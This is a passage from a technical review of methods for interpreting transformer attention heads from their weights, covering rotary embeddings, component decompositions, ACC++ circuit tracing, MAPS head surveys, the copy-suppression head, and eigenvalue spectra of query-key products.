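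The finished decomposition uses 9,972 components, of which 205 matter at an average position. When the model runs only on the components whose estimated importance is above zero, its loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so keeping only these components loses a good deal of performance. The importance estimates aren't fully reliable either. An adversary that takes 20 optimisation steps to choose which supposedly unimportant components to remove changes the predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) of 0.83. With 320 steps, the divergence is 40 and the predictions are useless.

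### One curve for each pair of components

A component of the query matrix can write to all six heads at once. Let $u_c^h$ be the 128 numbers in $u_c$ that belong to head $h$, and let $\hat x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$ after RMSNorm. Leaving out the small remainders, the head's score is a sum over pairs of a query component $c$ and a key component $c'$:

$$s^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot\hat x_i)\left[(u_c^h)^\top R^{-r}\,u_{c'}^h\right](v_{c'}\cdot\hat x_j).$$

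The bracket contains only weights and the offset $r$, so for each head, a pair of components has a single curve that shows how strongly the two interact at every distance. As in Gemma 7B, the curve is a sum of cosines and sines, here 64 of each. The model's second layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, which makes 720 pairs. A vocabulary table for the same head would have 2.5 billion cells at each offset.

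To compare pairs, Bushnaq and colleagues define a static interaction strength. They multiply the bracket by the lengths of $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$, so that the strength doesn't change if one doubles $u_c$ and halves $v_c$, which leaves the component the same. The strength also needs a sign, which can differ from the bracket's. For example, if the bracket is 5, the query component's activation is usually around 2 and the key component's is usually around −3, the pair contributes about −30 to the score. The weights don't determine which sign an activation usually has, so they take it from the component's average activation on the tokens where it matters, which they admit is cheating slightly.

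One sign per component may not always be enough. In some decompositions, a component appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A curve with the average sign would be upside down for one of the two computations.

For plotting, they also subtract each head's mean strength and divide by its standard deviation, because each head has its own softmax. This makes the shapes of the curves comparable but hides how sharply a head attends. Doubling all of a head's scores concentrates its attention but leaves the standardised curves unchanged.

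### Previous-token attention in several heads at once

Head 1 in the second layer (counting heads from 0) gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also give that token a substantial share. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the cause among the components with the largest weights. The largest query component, number 316, is important at 96.7% of positions, and the largest key component, number 329, at 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but also have sizeable weights in other heads.

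The static interaction of these two components is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones. This holds in head 1 and, to varying degrees, in every other head of the layer except head 4. Since both components are active almost everywhere, the pair works roughly like the learned position bias in T5, although the activations still vary in size from token to token. The decomposition separates out this nearly positional part of the score, which a vocabulary table under RoPE would mix into every cell.

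Bushnaq and colleagues then tested this explanation by running the model. Removing query component 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. This doesn't show that the effect comes from 316's interaction with key component 329, because 316 also interacts with other key components. So they subtracted only the contribution of this pair from the attention scores on example prompts, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared in all these heads.

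It is less clear why several heads should do the same thing. Each head can pass on only 128 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so several heads together could copy more of the previous token's vector. There is some support for this on the value side, where the directions that different heads read from overlap about as little as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak.

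### "It" and "is"

At longer distances, component 316 pairs with a different key component, 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and", and is important at 16% of positions. The offsets at which the two interact most strongly differ between heads. Head 4 can attend to these tokens many positions back, while most of the other heads attend only a few positions back.

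Another pair looks more like a cell in an ordinary query-key table. Query component 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and key component 218 responds to "it". Together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it", mainly in head 3 and a little in head 5. A vocabulary table would split this rule into separate cells, one for each combination of verb form and spelling of "it". Another key component, 485, responds most strongly to "there" and covers phrases such as "there is".

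Component 308 is active on most linking verbs, but it usually affects attention only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a query needs a matching key. The rule is also cruder than English grammar, since a verb late in a text often attends to an "it" in an unrelated earlier sentence.

### How much came from the weights

Apart from their signs, the curves come from the weights alone, but nearly everything else required text. The components and the importance estimates come from training on text, and the components' names come from examples of what activates them. Without those examples, nobody could tell that the curve for components 308 and 218 concerns "is" and "it".

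In the first layer, one could find the names without running the model, because multiplying each reading direction by the normalised embeddings would give the component's activation for every token in the vocabulary. But all the behaviours described here occur in the second layer, where the residual stream also contains the first layer's output.

The activations already include the RMSNorm scale at their position, so a recorded score splits exactly into pairs, apart from the remainders. The curves don't include the scale, so someone with only the curves could still rank the wrong token first, as in GPT-2.

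### One matrix per head in ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a single text and trace why a head attended to a particular token. Their method, ACC++, refines attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella published in 2025. Both versions use the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's query-key product into a sum of parts:

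$$W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top .$$

The query-side directions $a_k$ are mutually orthogonal, as are the key-side directions $b_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each pair. Under RoPE, the product and its decomposition differ for every offset. ACC worked with these position-specific matrices, which made the code complicated.

ACC++ gets by with one matrix per head. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns a long residual stream vector into a short query, so it has no ordinary inverse. If its rows are linearly independent, however, it has a pseudo-inverse

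$$W_Q^+=W_Q^\top\,(W_QW_Q^\top)^{-1},\qquad W_QW_Q^+=I .$$

For any short vector, $W_Q^+$ gives a long vector that $W_Q$ maps back to it. One can therefore insert $W_QW_Q^+$ in front of the rotated query without changing anything:

$$R^iW_Qx_i=W_Q\left(W_Q^+R^iW_Q\right)x_i=W_Q\,M_i\,x_i .$$

The same step on the key side gives $N_j=W_K^+R^jW_K$, and the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=(M_ix_i)^\top\,W_Q^\top W_K\,(N_jx_j).$$

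The matrix in the middle no longer depends on position. Bias vectors disappear in the same way, since $W_Qx+b=W_Q(x+W_Q^+b)$.

In exact arithmetic, this only requires independent rows, but on a computer the matrices must also have a small enough condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. If this ratio is very large, the pseudo-inverse magnifies rounding errors, and $W_QW_Q^+$ is no longer close to the identity. Franco and colleagues checked every head of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and found condition numbers below 1,000, usually far below. At a condition number of 1,000, the computation loses about three of the seven significant digits of single-precision arithmetic, so the step is safe in these models.

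### Position moves into the input vectors

One can test whether this gives a fixed token-to-token table by putting the embeddings back in. With $W_E$ directly on both sides, the single matrix gives $T_0$, the table for a token attending to itself. The table for tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(M_iW_E)^\top\,W_{QK}\,(N_jW_E)=T_{i-j},$$

and this is the same offset-dependent table as before. The rows and columns now carry the position that the matrix has lost.

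In the earlier example of a key a quarter turn ahead of its query, the fixed matrix gives 0 for the original vectors. It gives the correct 0.84 at offset 1 only after $M_i$ and $N_j$ have turned the vectors, and this requires knowing their positions.

The directions from the singular value decomposition have the same limitation. A vector $o$ at position $i$ has strength $a_k^\top M_i\,o$ along direction $a_k$, which equals $(M_i^\top a_k)^\top o$. The head therefore reads a different residual-stream direction, $M_i^\top a_k$, at each position. This direction changes very little between neighbouring positions if $a_k$ is made up of slowly rotating pairs, but it can change a lot if $a_k$ is made up of fast ones.

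None of this is a problem for ACC++, because it is always applied to a specific text, where every token's position is known. Franco and colleagues claim only that one matrix per head computes the attention scores correctly, which it does. In Gemma 2, these are the scores before the model caps them.

### Tracing why a head attended to a token

ACC++ starts a trace from a head and a token that the head attends to strongly. It splits the vector at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components, then splits each output along the directions $a_k$. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the 144 earlier components and 64 directions give about 9,200 candidate signals. A full path expansion would have far more terms, because ACC++ treats each component's output as a single vector, whatever paths led to it. It does the same on the key side with the directions $b_k$.

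The method then ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. A signal counts only if it raises the chosen token's score more than the scores of competing tokens, so one that adds 5 to every token's score doesn't count. ACC instead ranked signals with a linear approximation, which included many that didn't matter.

ACC++ removes signals in rank order, starting with the highest, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect object identification task, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight the token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The removed signals are the explanation for this attention weight. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them, but it can't trace back through an MLP layer.

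Franco and colleagues compared both versions on three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, and a "greater-than" task with numbers. The table gives the average size of a traced circuit, with heads and other components as nodes and signals as edges.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
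| | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gender pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The smaller circuits agree with published reference circuits about as well as circuits from ACC and patching methods do. This agreement is limited support, because GPT-2 Small has many different circuits for the name task. In a better test, removing the signals while the model ran changed performance on the name task substantially, and much more than removing random signals in the same way. The residual stream still kept almost the same direction (cosine similarity near 0.99) and length.

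These results show that the attention depends on the traced signals, but not that those signals alone would produce it, because the search stops as soon as it has removed enough to break the attention.

The equations omit normalisation and write the head's input as a plain sum of component outputs. All three models normalise this sum before it reaches the head, so the split is exact only after dividing each output by the scale recorded at its position. The calculation treats this scale as fixed, as direct logit attribution does, although removing a signal would change it. The error should be small here because removing the signals barely changes the length of the residual stream.

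### The same head with different signals

Most signals in these circuits use a single direction, which makes them easier to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each of about 51,000 signals, based on texts where the signal was strong. They then tested whether a language-model judge accepted the description more often for such texts than for random ones. It did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. GPT-2 is the only one of the three without RoPE, so directions that shift with position may partly explain the lower rates in the other two, but the models also differ in many other ways.

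The descriptions helped explain why GPT-2's circuits for the name task fall into two groups, depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". A late head uses this mark to find and copy the name. When the recipient's name comes first, the mark would pick out the wrong person, and the same head responds instead to more general cues about sentence structure. The head's weights are the same in both cases. A single label for it, whether based on its tables or on one set of prompts, would miss one of the two mechanisms.

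### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't use the weight product at all. They choose a feature, such as "is a fruit", and collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts. They then compare pairs that match in this feature with pairs that don't:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\left[q\,k^\top\mid\text{match}\right]-\mathbb E\left[q\,k^\top\mid\text{no match}\right].$$

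Anything equally present in both groups cancels. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature occupies. In small artificial models with two known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both.

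Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. When they swapped two keys' coordinates in this five-dimensional space, attention moved from one item to the other, though not completely. They also prompted the model to locate one of nine objects placed in labelled boxes. Box order took up two or three dimensions, and object identity took up nine or ten. Swapping the keys' coordinates in both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention.

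Lee and colleagues' formula for the attention score includes no rotation, although Llama and Qwen3, their second model, both use RoPE. They don't state whether they recorded queries and keys before or after the rotation. They split attention scores into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. These parts add up to the model's actual scores only if the recorded vectors are the ones that enter the dot product, after rotation and, in Qwen3, after queries and keys are normalised. In that case, the vectors already include every scale, so the method doesn't need to correct for any.

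The averages in $\Delta C$ would then affect fast and slow pairs very differently. Averaging over 100 consecutive positions shrinks a piece of a key that turns by 1 radian per token to about half a percent of its length, but hardly changes a very slow piece. If matching keys occur at many different positions, the method will mainly find features in the slow pairs. In the box prompts, by contrast, the third box is always in nearly the same place, so the dimensions for "order" could partly reflect the rotation at that place rather than information about order that the model encoded.

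### Replacing the vocabulary

A query-key table whose rows and columns are components or recorded vectors can describe heads beyond the first layer, where a table built from embeddings covers only a small part of the score. A component that reads "it" from the residual stream does so regardless of which earlier layer put the information there. The tables are also small enough to inspect. A head in the model of Bushnaq and colleagues has 720 curves, and an average ACC++ circuit has a few hundred signals at most.

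All three methods keep the rotation. Bushnaq and colleagues plot it as a curve, Franco and colleagues apply it to the inputs, and Lee and colleagues probably average over it. The curves are the most useful for reading weights because they show which interactions depend on the distance between tokens and which hold at any distance.

Depth also remains a problem. For the prompt "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components that make their four-layer model predict "her". Six components were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. But when an adversary could also switch on parts of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against this kept 150 components, and even these didn't capture the whole computation.

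The rows of a vocabulary table have names from the start, so one can look up "Knesset" without a text that mentions it. These methods give up that advantage, and their rows get names from examples, from a language model's description or from the researcher who chose the feature. An interaction that occurs in none of the texts used will have no row, or a row that nobody can name.

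## Surveys that classify heads from weights alone

Vocabulary tables are still useful for studying large models with many layers, provided one reads the output side. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) computed an output-value table for every attention head in six language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used the tables to find heads that perform operations such as naming a country's capital. They call this method MAPS.

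### Scoring a head for a relation

An output-value table has billions of cells, so Elhelo and Geva check only the cells that bear on a chosen relation. For each relation they collected a list of token pairs $(s,t)$, such as "France" and "Paris". With $M=W_UW_{OV}W_E$ for a head's table, its score for the relation is

$$\phi=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } t \text{ among the } k \text{ largest entries in the column of } s}{\text{number of pairs}} .$$

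They set $k$ to 10 for most relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and two Pythia models. For the two Llama 3.1 models they set it to 25, because a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of the same word. For copying they used stricter values, 1 and 3. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. GPT-2's vocabulary has 43 usable pairs of country and capital, so a head must get at least seven right. Looking for $t$ among the smallest entries instead finds heads that suppress the answer.

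The 20 relations include word to first letter, verb to past tense, country to language and English to Spanish. Both words in each pair must be single tokens.

A matrix might reach the 15% threshold by accident if tokens have similar embeddings, so Elhelo and Geva also scored random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the trained ones in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 out of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads.

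Comparison with random matrices doesn't rule out every accidental match, however. A head that only copies also raises the logits of tokens whose unembedding vectors resemble the attended token's, and "bigger" may well be among the ten closest to "big". Such a head would score on the relation "adjective to comparative" without containing any rule about comparatives. Such overlaps might partly explain why 38% of the labelled heads in GPT-2 XL have relations from more than one category.

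### Comparing the scores with what heads write on text

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last position by the unembedding and counted how often the right answer, here "London", was among the top $k$ tokens. This gave each head a second score, measured on text, which they correlated with the score from its table. They did this both with the head attending only to the source word and with its normal attention.

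| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.97 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| Work to location | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.66 / 0.39 |

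The first correlation in each cell is for attention to the source word only, and the second is for normal attention. Most are high, which is remarkable because the token-to-token tables ignore everything the earlier layers add. Some of the low correlations occur because no head in GPT-2 XL scores above 5% for last letters, which leaves little to correlate.

The results also hold for words that the tokenizer splits. Elhelo and Geva repeated the experiment with source words of several tokens, for 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting. In 53 of them, the correlation was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower.

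A correlation across heads shows that the tables rank heads in roughly the right order for a relation, but not that a head that scores 50% will produce half of the capitals when the model runs on text.

### Removing the heads that score highest

Elhelo and Geva also gave the models tasks such as completing "The capital of France is" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. They compared the loss of accuracy with the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

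| Task | Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Name copying | Pythia 12B | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Country to language | Pythia 12B | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
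| Noun to pronoun | Pythia 12B | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Pythia 12B the damage was also fairly specific. Removing the 75 capital heads changed the model's average accuracy on two other tasks only from 0.89 to 0.90, but removing the comparative heads lowered accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

These tests support the ranking more than the individual labels. The removed sets include heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150 or 250, while only 31 heads in Pythia 12B reach the 15% threshold for capitals. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 154 heads made no difference to pronouns, so the model must have another way to choose pronouns.

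### Heads that the tables miss

Researchers had already identified some heads in GPT-2 Small by running the model on the indirect object identification task, so MAPS can be checked against their results. They had found three heads that copy names, two that suppress them, and several backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed. MAPS labelled all five main heads correctly but missed one backup of each kind. It also found 21 more name-copying heads, six of which were known backups. For the other 15, scores from the tables had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on text. Most of them therefore probably do copy names but were not used in the task, so a search on chosen prompts would have missed them.

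The method can find only operations expressible as pairs of tokens, which excludes heads that attend by position and heads that deal with idioms. The table also covers only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses heads that work through another head's keys, such as the previous-token head of the two-layer model.

This is probably one reason why the method finds little in early layers. Elhelo and Geva also tried to describe heads without choosing relations first. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they picked the 30 tokens whose embeddings the output-value product lengthens the most, listed the top five entries in each token's column, and used GPT-4o to look for a pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. One pattern that nobody had listed beforehand links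 a unit of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

### Why the output side holds up better

Five of the six models use rotary embeddings, but these leave the values unrotated, so a single output-value table covers all distances.

Normalisation also matters less here than in a query-key table. The attended token's scale changes the size of a head's output but not its direction, so the order of the entries within a column stays the same, and the MAPS score depends only on that order. Finding which of several earlier tokens gets the most attention from a query-key table requires comparing columns that each have their own unknown divisor.

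Depth is still a problem on the output side. By layer 20, the vector at "England" contains the outputs of many heads and MLP layers, and the head multiplies all of them by $W_{OV}$. The high correlations suggest that, for many relations, the part that identifies the word still determines most of what such heads write. Elhelo and Geva did not study the query-key product, so MAPS describes what a head writes if it attends to a word, but not when it does.

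### Passing the embeddings through the first MLP

For five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva did not use the raw embeddings. They first passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, with the normalisation that precedes it, and then multiplied by the head's weights:

$$M'=W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

The amendment doesn't apply to heads in the first attention layer, because they read the residual stream before this MLP has written to it. It was already common for GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) call the result the effective embedding and support its use with an experiment. They subtracted the raw embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. On 3,000 documents, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. A table built from the raw embedding therefore describes how heads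 in later layers would respond to a vector that those layers evidently don't need.

This may be partly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The embedding must also serve as an output vector, and the first MLP layer can turn it into something more useful for later layers.

The amended table still requires no text, because the MLP layer can be evaluated once for every token in the vocabulary, as in the jet expansions. But it ignores the output of the first attention layer. One must also choose whether to include the first MLP, and the weights alone don't determine which version is better. For Llama 3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva left it out because they got better results without it. They could compare the two versions because they already knew which capital belongs to which country, but someone looking for an unknown operation has no known answers to check against.

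### The copy-suppression head of GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0) in far more detail than a survey can give any single head. It is one of the two main heads that suppress names. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

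They first found this behaviour on text. They sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most and judged 80% of the sample to be copy suppression. They then looked for the mechanism in the weights.

The output-side test used the amended table $M'$. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". The head's behaviour on real text agreed closely with the table. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

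The query side needed a bigger change. This head looks for the token the model is about to predict, which is usually different from the token at the attending position. McDougall and colleagues therefore put unembedding vectors on the query side and effective embeddings on the key side:

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

In this table, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The calculation scaled all vectors to the same length to imitate LayerNorm and left out the query and key biases, which had little effect. With effective embeddings on both sides, the diagonal stood out much less, so the head doesn't just match similar tokens. The usual query-key table, with the current token on the query side, would have been unlikely to reveal the mechanism.

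### How much behaviour the tables explain

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. To get this number, they removed everything else from the head's direct effect on the logits. Of the vector that each attended token contributes, they kept only the part that lowers that same token's logit. And they kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, replacing the rest with averages. With $D$ for the average KL divergence from the normal predictions, the share explained is

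$$1-\frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head removed}}}=0.769 .$$

This is a strong result for a description of a head on ordinary text, but it doesn't measure the tables. The experiment uses the attention weights that the running model computed for the tokens it keeps, and it also takes the model's predictions at layer 10 from the run. The same description recovers only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in the loss.

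A stricter version of the experiment comes closer to testing the query-key table. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each token using only the component of the query input along that token's unembedding vector, and left the output side unchanged. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they counted related words such as "pier" and "Pier" together and fitted a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, but the fitting used text, not only the weights.

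So a table in which 95.7% of the rows look right accounts for only a quarter of the behaviour when it alone determines the attention. The diagonal test uses pure unembedding vectors as queries, but the real query contains much else that the head responds to. On the name task, the part of the query perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector contributed slightly more to the attention than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues say they don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

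The key side was also only approximately right. In the cases where the head mattered most, replacing the key input with its component along the effective embedding lowered the attention by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. A better approximation was the vector that reached layer 10 when the model ran with attention blocked to everything except the current token and the start token. With that vector, the median drop was 0.06. It still depends almost entirely on the token, but computing it takes ten layers of the model instead of one MLP.

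The head also complicates removal experiments. Removing the heads that copy a name leaves the two suppressing heads with less to suppress, so they stop pushing the name down. On the name task, this accounted for 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads. A small drop in accuracy after a removal, as for pronouns in Llama 3.1 70B, could therefore mean that later heads made up for the loss, a possibility Elhelo and Geva didn't test.

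### Every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones

One can also try to classify heads by the eigenvalues of their weight products, without using a vocabulary. In the one-layer model, positive eigenvalues of the output-value product indicated copying. In September 2026, O'Desky surveyed the query-key products of 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found a pattern that proved unrelated to language.

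Any query-key product is the sum of a symmetric part, $S=\frac12(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^\top)$, and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part gives the average of the score for $x$ attending to $y$ and the score for $y$ attending to $x$. Its eigenvalues are real. Each eigenvector is a direction in the residual stream, and its eigenvalue has the same sign as that direction's score against itself. Negative eigenvalues alone don't show that a head avoids tokens like the present one.

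In all 9,512 heads, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. O'Desky proves that this must happen whenever the stacked map, which sends a vector $x$ to its query and key together, is surjective. The map is surjective if every possible pair of a query and a key comes from some $x$. Almost all matrices meet this condition if the head dimension is at most half the width of the residual stream.

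A short calculation shows where the equal numbers come from. The score of a vector against itself is

$$x^\top S\,x=(W_Qx)\cdot(W_Kx)=\tfrac14\lVert (W_Q+W_K)x\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert (W_Q-W_K)x\rVert^2 .$$

With a head dimension of $n$, this is a sum of $n$ squares minus a sum of $n$ other squares. If the stacked map is surjective, the $2n$ quantities being squared can vary independently. By Sylvester's law of inertia, $S$ then has exactly $n$ positive and $n$ negative eigenvalues. For a head of GPT-2 Small, $S$ has 64 positive, 64 negative and 640 zero eigenvalues, and these counts would be the same with random weights.

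O'Desky's survey leaves out LayerNorm. In nearly all cases this doesn't change the count, because folding LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives two other matrices, and the theorem applies to those too. Rotary embeddings don't change the count either, since a rotated query matrix is another query matrix. LayerNorm and rotary embeddings do change the sizes of the eigenvalues.

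### The 33 negative eigenvalues

The theorem undercuts an earlier interpretation of a head in GPT-2 Small. By O'Desky's account, Migliarini reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of the head's symmetric part were negative, and suggested that the negative ones made the head "self-suppressing". Migliarini had counted only the 64 eigenvalues largest in absolute value, but there are 128 in total, of which 64 are negative.

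Every head has negative eigenvalues, so their presence can't explain what distinguishes this one. The theorem doesn't fix how many of the largest 64 are negative, so that number could have been informative. Sixty would have made the head unusual, but the actual number is 33, one more than half.

Negative query-key eigenvalues describe a head's attention, whereas the head lowers logits through its output-value product. In the copy-suppression head, for example, the output-value table has a negative diagonal, but attention depends on a query-key table with large positive diagonal entries.

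The sizes of the eigenvalues can carry information that the number of each sign doesn't. For example, if a head has dimension 1 and the residual stream has two coordinates, with $W_Q=(1,\;0)$ and $W_K=(1,\;0.1)$, the symmetric part has eigenvalues 1.0025 and −0.0025. One is positive and one is negative, as the theorem requires, but the head scores nearly every vector positively against itself. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* also interprets negative query-key eigenvalues as suppression, in its two-head model. One head has an eigenvalue of about −17.5, and the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is −0.65. This interpretation relies on the sizes of the eigenvalues of the full query-key product, not its symmetric part, so O'Desky's theorem doesn't refute it. It would still need a test of where the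 head attends.

### What training does shape

In a random query-key product, the symmetric part holds on average about half of the squared norm. Between 76% and 99% of the heads in each of O'Desky's models are above this baseline, so training makes attention more symmetric. It also shifts the balance between positive and negative sizes. O'Desky sorts heads by which side is stronger:

| Model | Positive side stronger | About equal | Negative side stronger |
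|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-13B | 75.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All fourteen models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Negative eigenvalues predominate in about 42 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Within a head, the positive and negative eigenvalues follow nearly the same distribution apart from a common factor. O'Desky can't say whether this regularity comes from the training data, the optimisation or the way the weights are set up, and says that the measures alone aren't enough to identify what a head computes.

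*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) had compared such measures with what heads do two months earlier, in seven models and with LayerNorm's gains folded in. In GPT-2 Small, heads with a larger share of positive eigenvalues in the full product tend to attend less to the previous token (correlation −0.63), attend more to earlier copies of the current token (0.59), and act more like induction heads (0.57).

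Li had predicted the opposite for induction heads, but the previous-token head has already done the shifting, so the induction head only has to match equal content. The key-composition score supports this explanation. For all three induction heads Li tested in GPT-2 Small, it ranked the same previous-token head first among earlier heads. The score did better here than on the pairs of heads Merullo and colleagues examined in that model.

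The meaning of a spectrum depends on the position encoding, however. Li ranked the heads in each model by the imaginary share of their total eigenvalue size, which indicates rotation. The five strongest previous-token heads had median percentiles of 14 to 26 in the four models with learned positions or ALiBi, and of 79 to 89 in the three with rotary embeddings. The probability of seven models separating this cleanly by chance is 0.029, the lowest value possible with that many models. A high imaginary share would therefore be evidence for a previous-token head in Llama but against one in GPT-2.

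A further problem with rotary models is that the directly multiplied product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Li and O'Desky both analyse, applies only to offset zero and omits all the sine terms. When Li deleted only the sine terms of one previous-token head in Pythia-410M, the model's loss on an induction test rose from 0.52 to 2.24. Li also trained small rotary models under a penalty that made the offset-zero product almost perfectly symmetric. These models took longer to learn, but their heads attended to the previous token just as those of unrestricted models did. The spectrum of the offset-zero product in such a head does not show the direction in which the head attends.

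None of the spectral measures predicted which heads a model depends on, either. Li removed the antisymmetric part from each head of GPT-2 Small in turn. This raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77 for one induction head, but barely changed it for most heads. Each measure's correlation with the increase in loss was about 0.1 or less.
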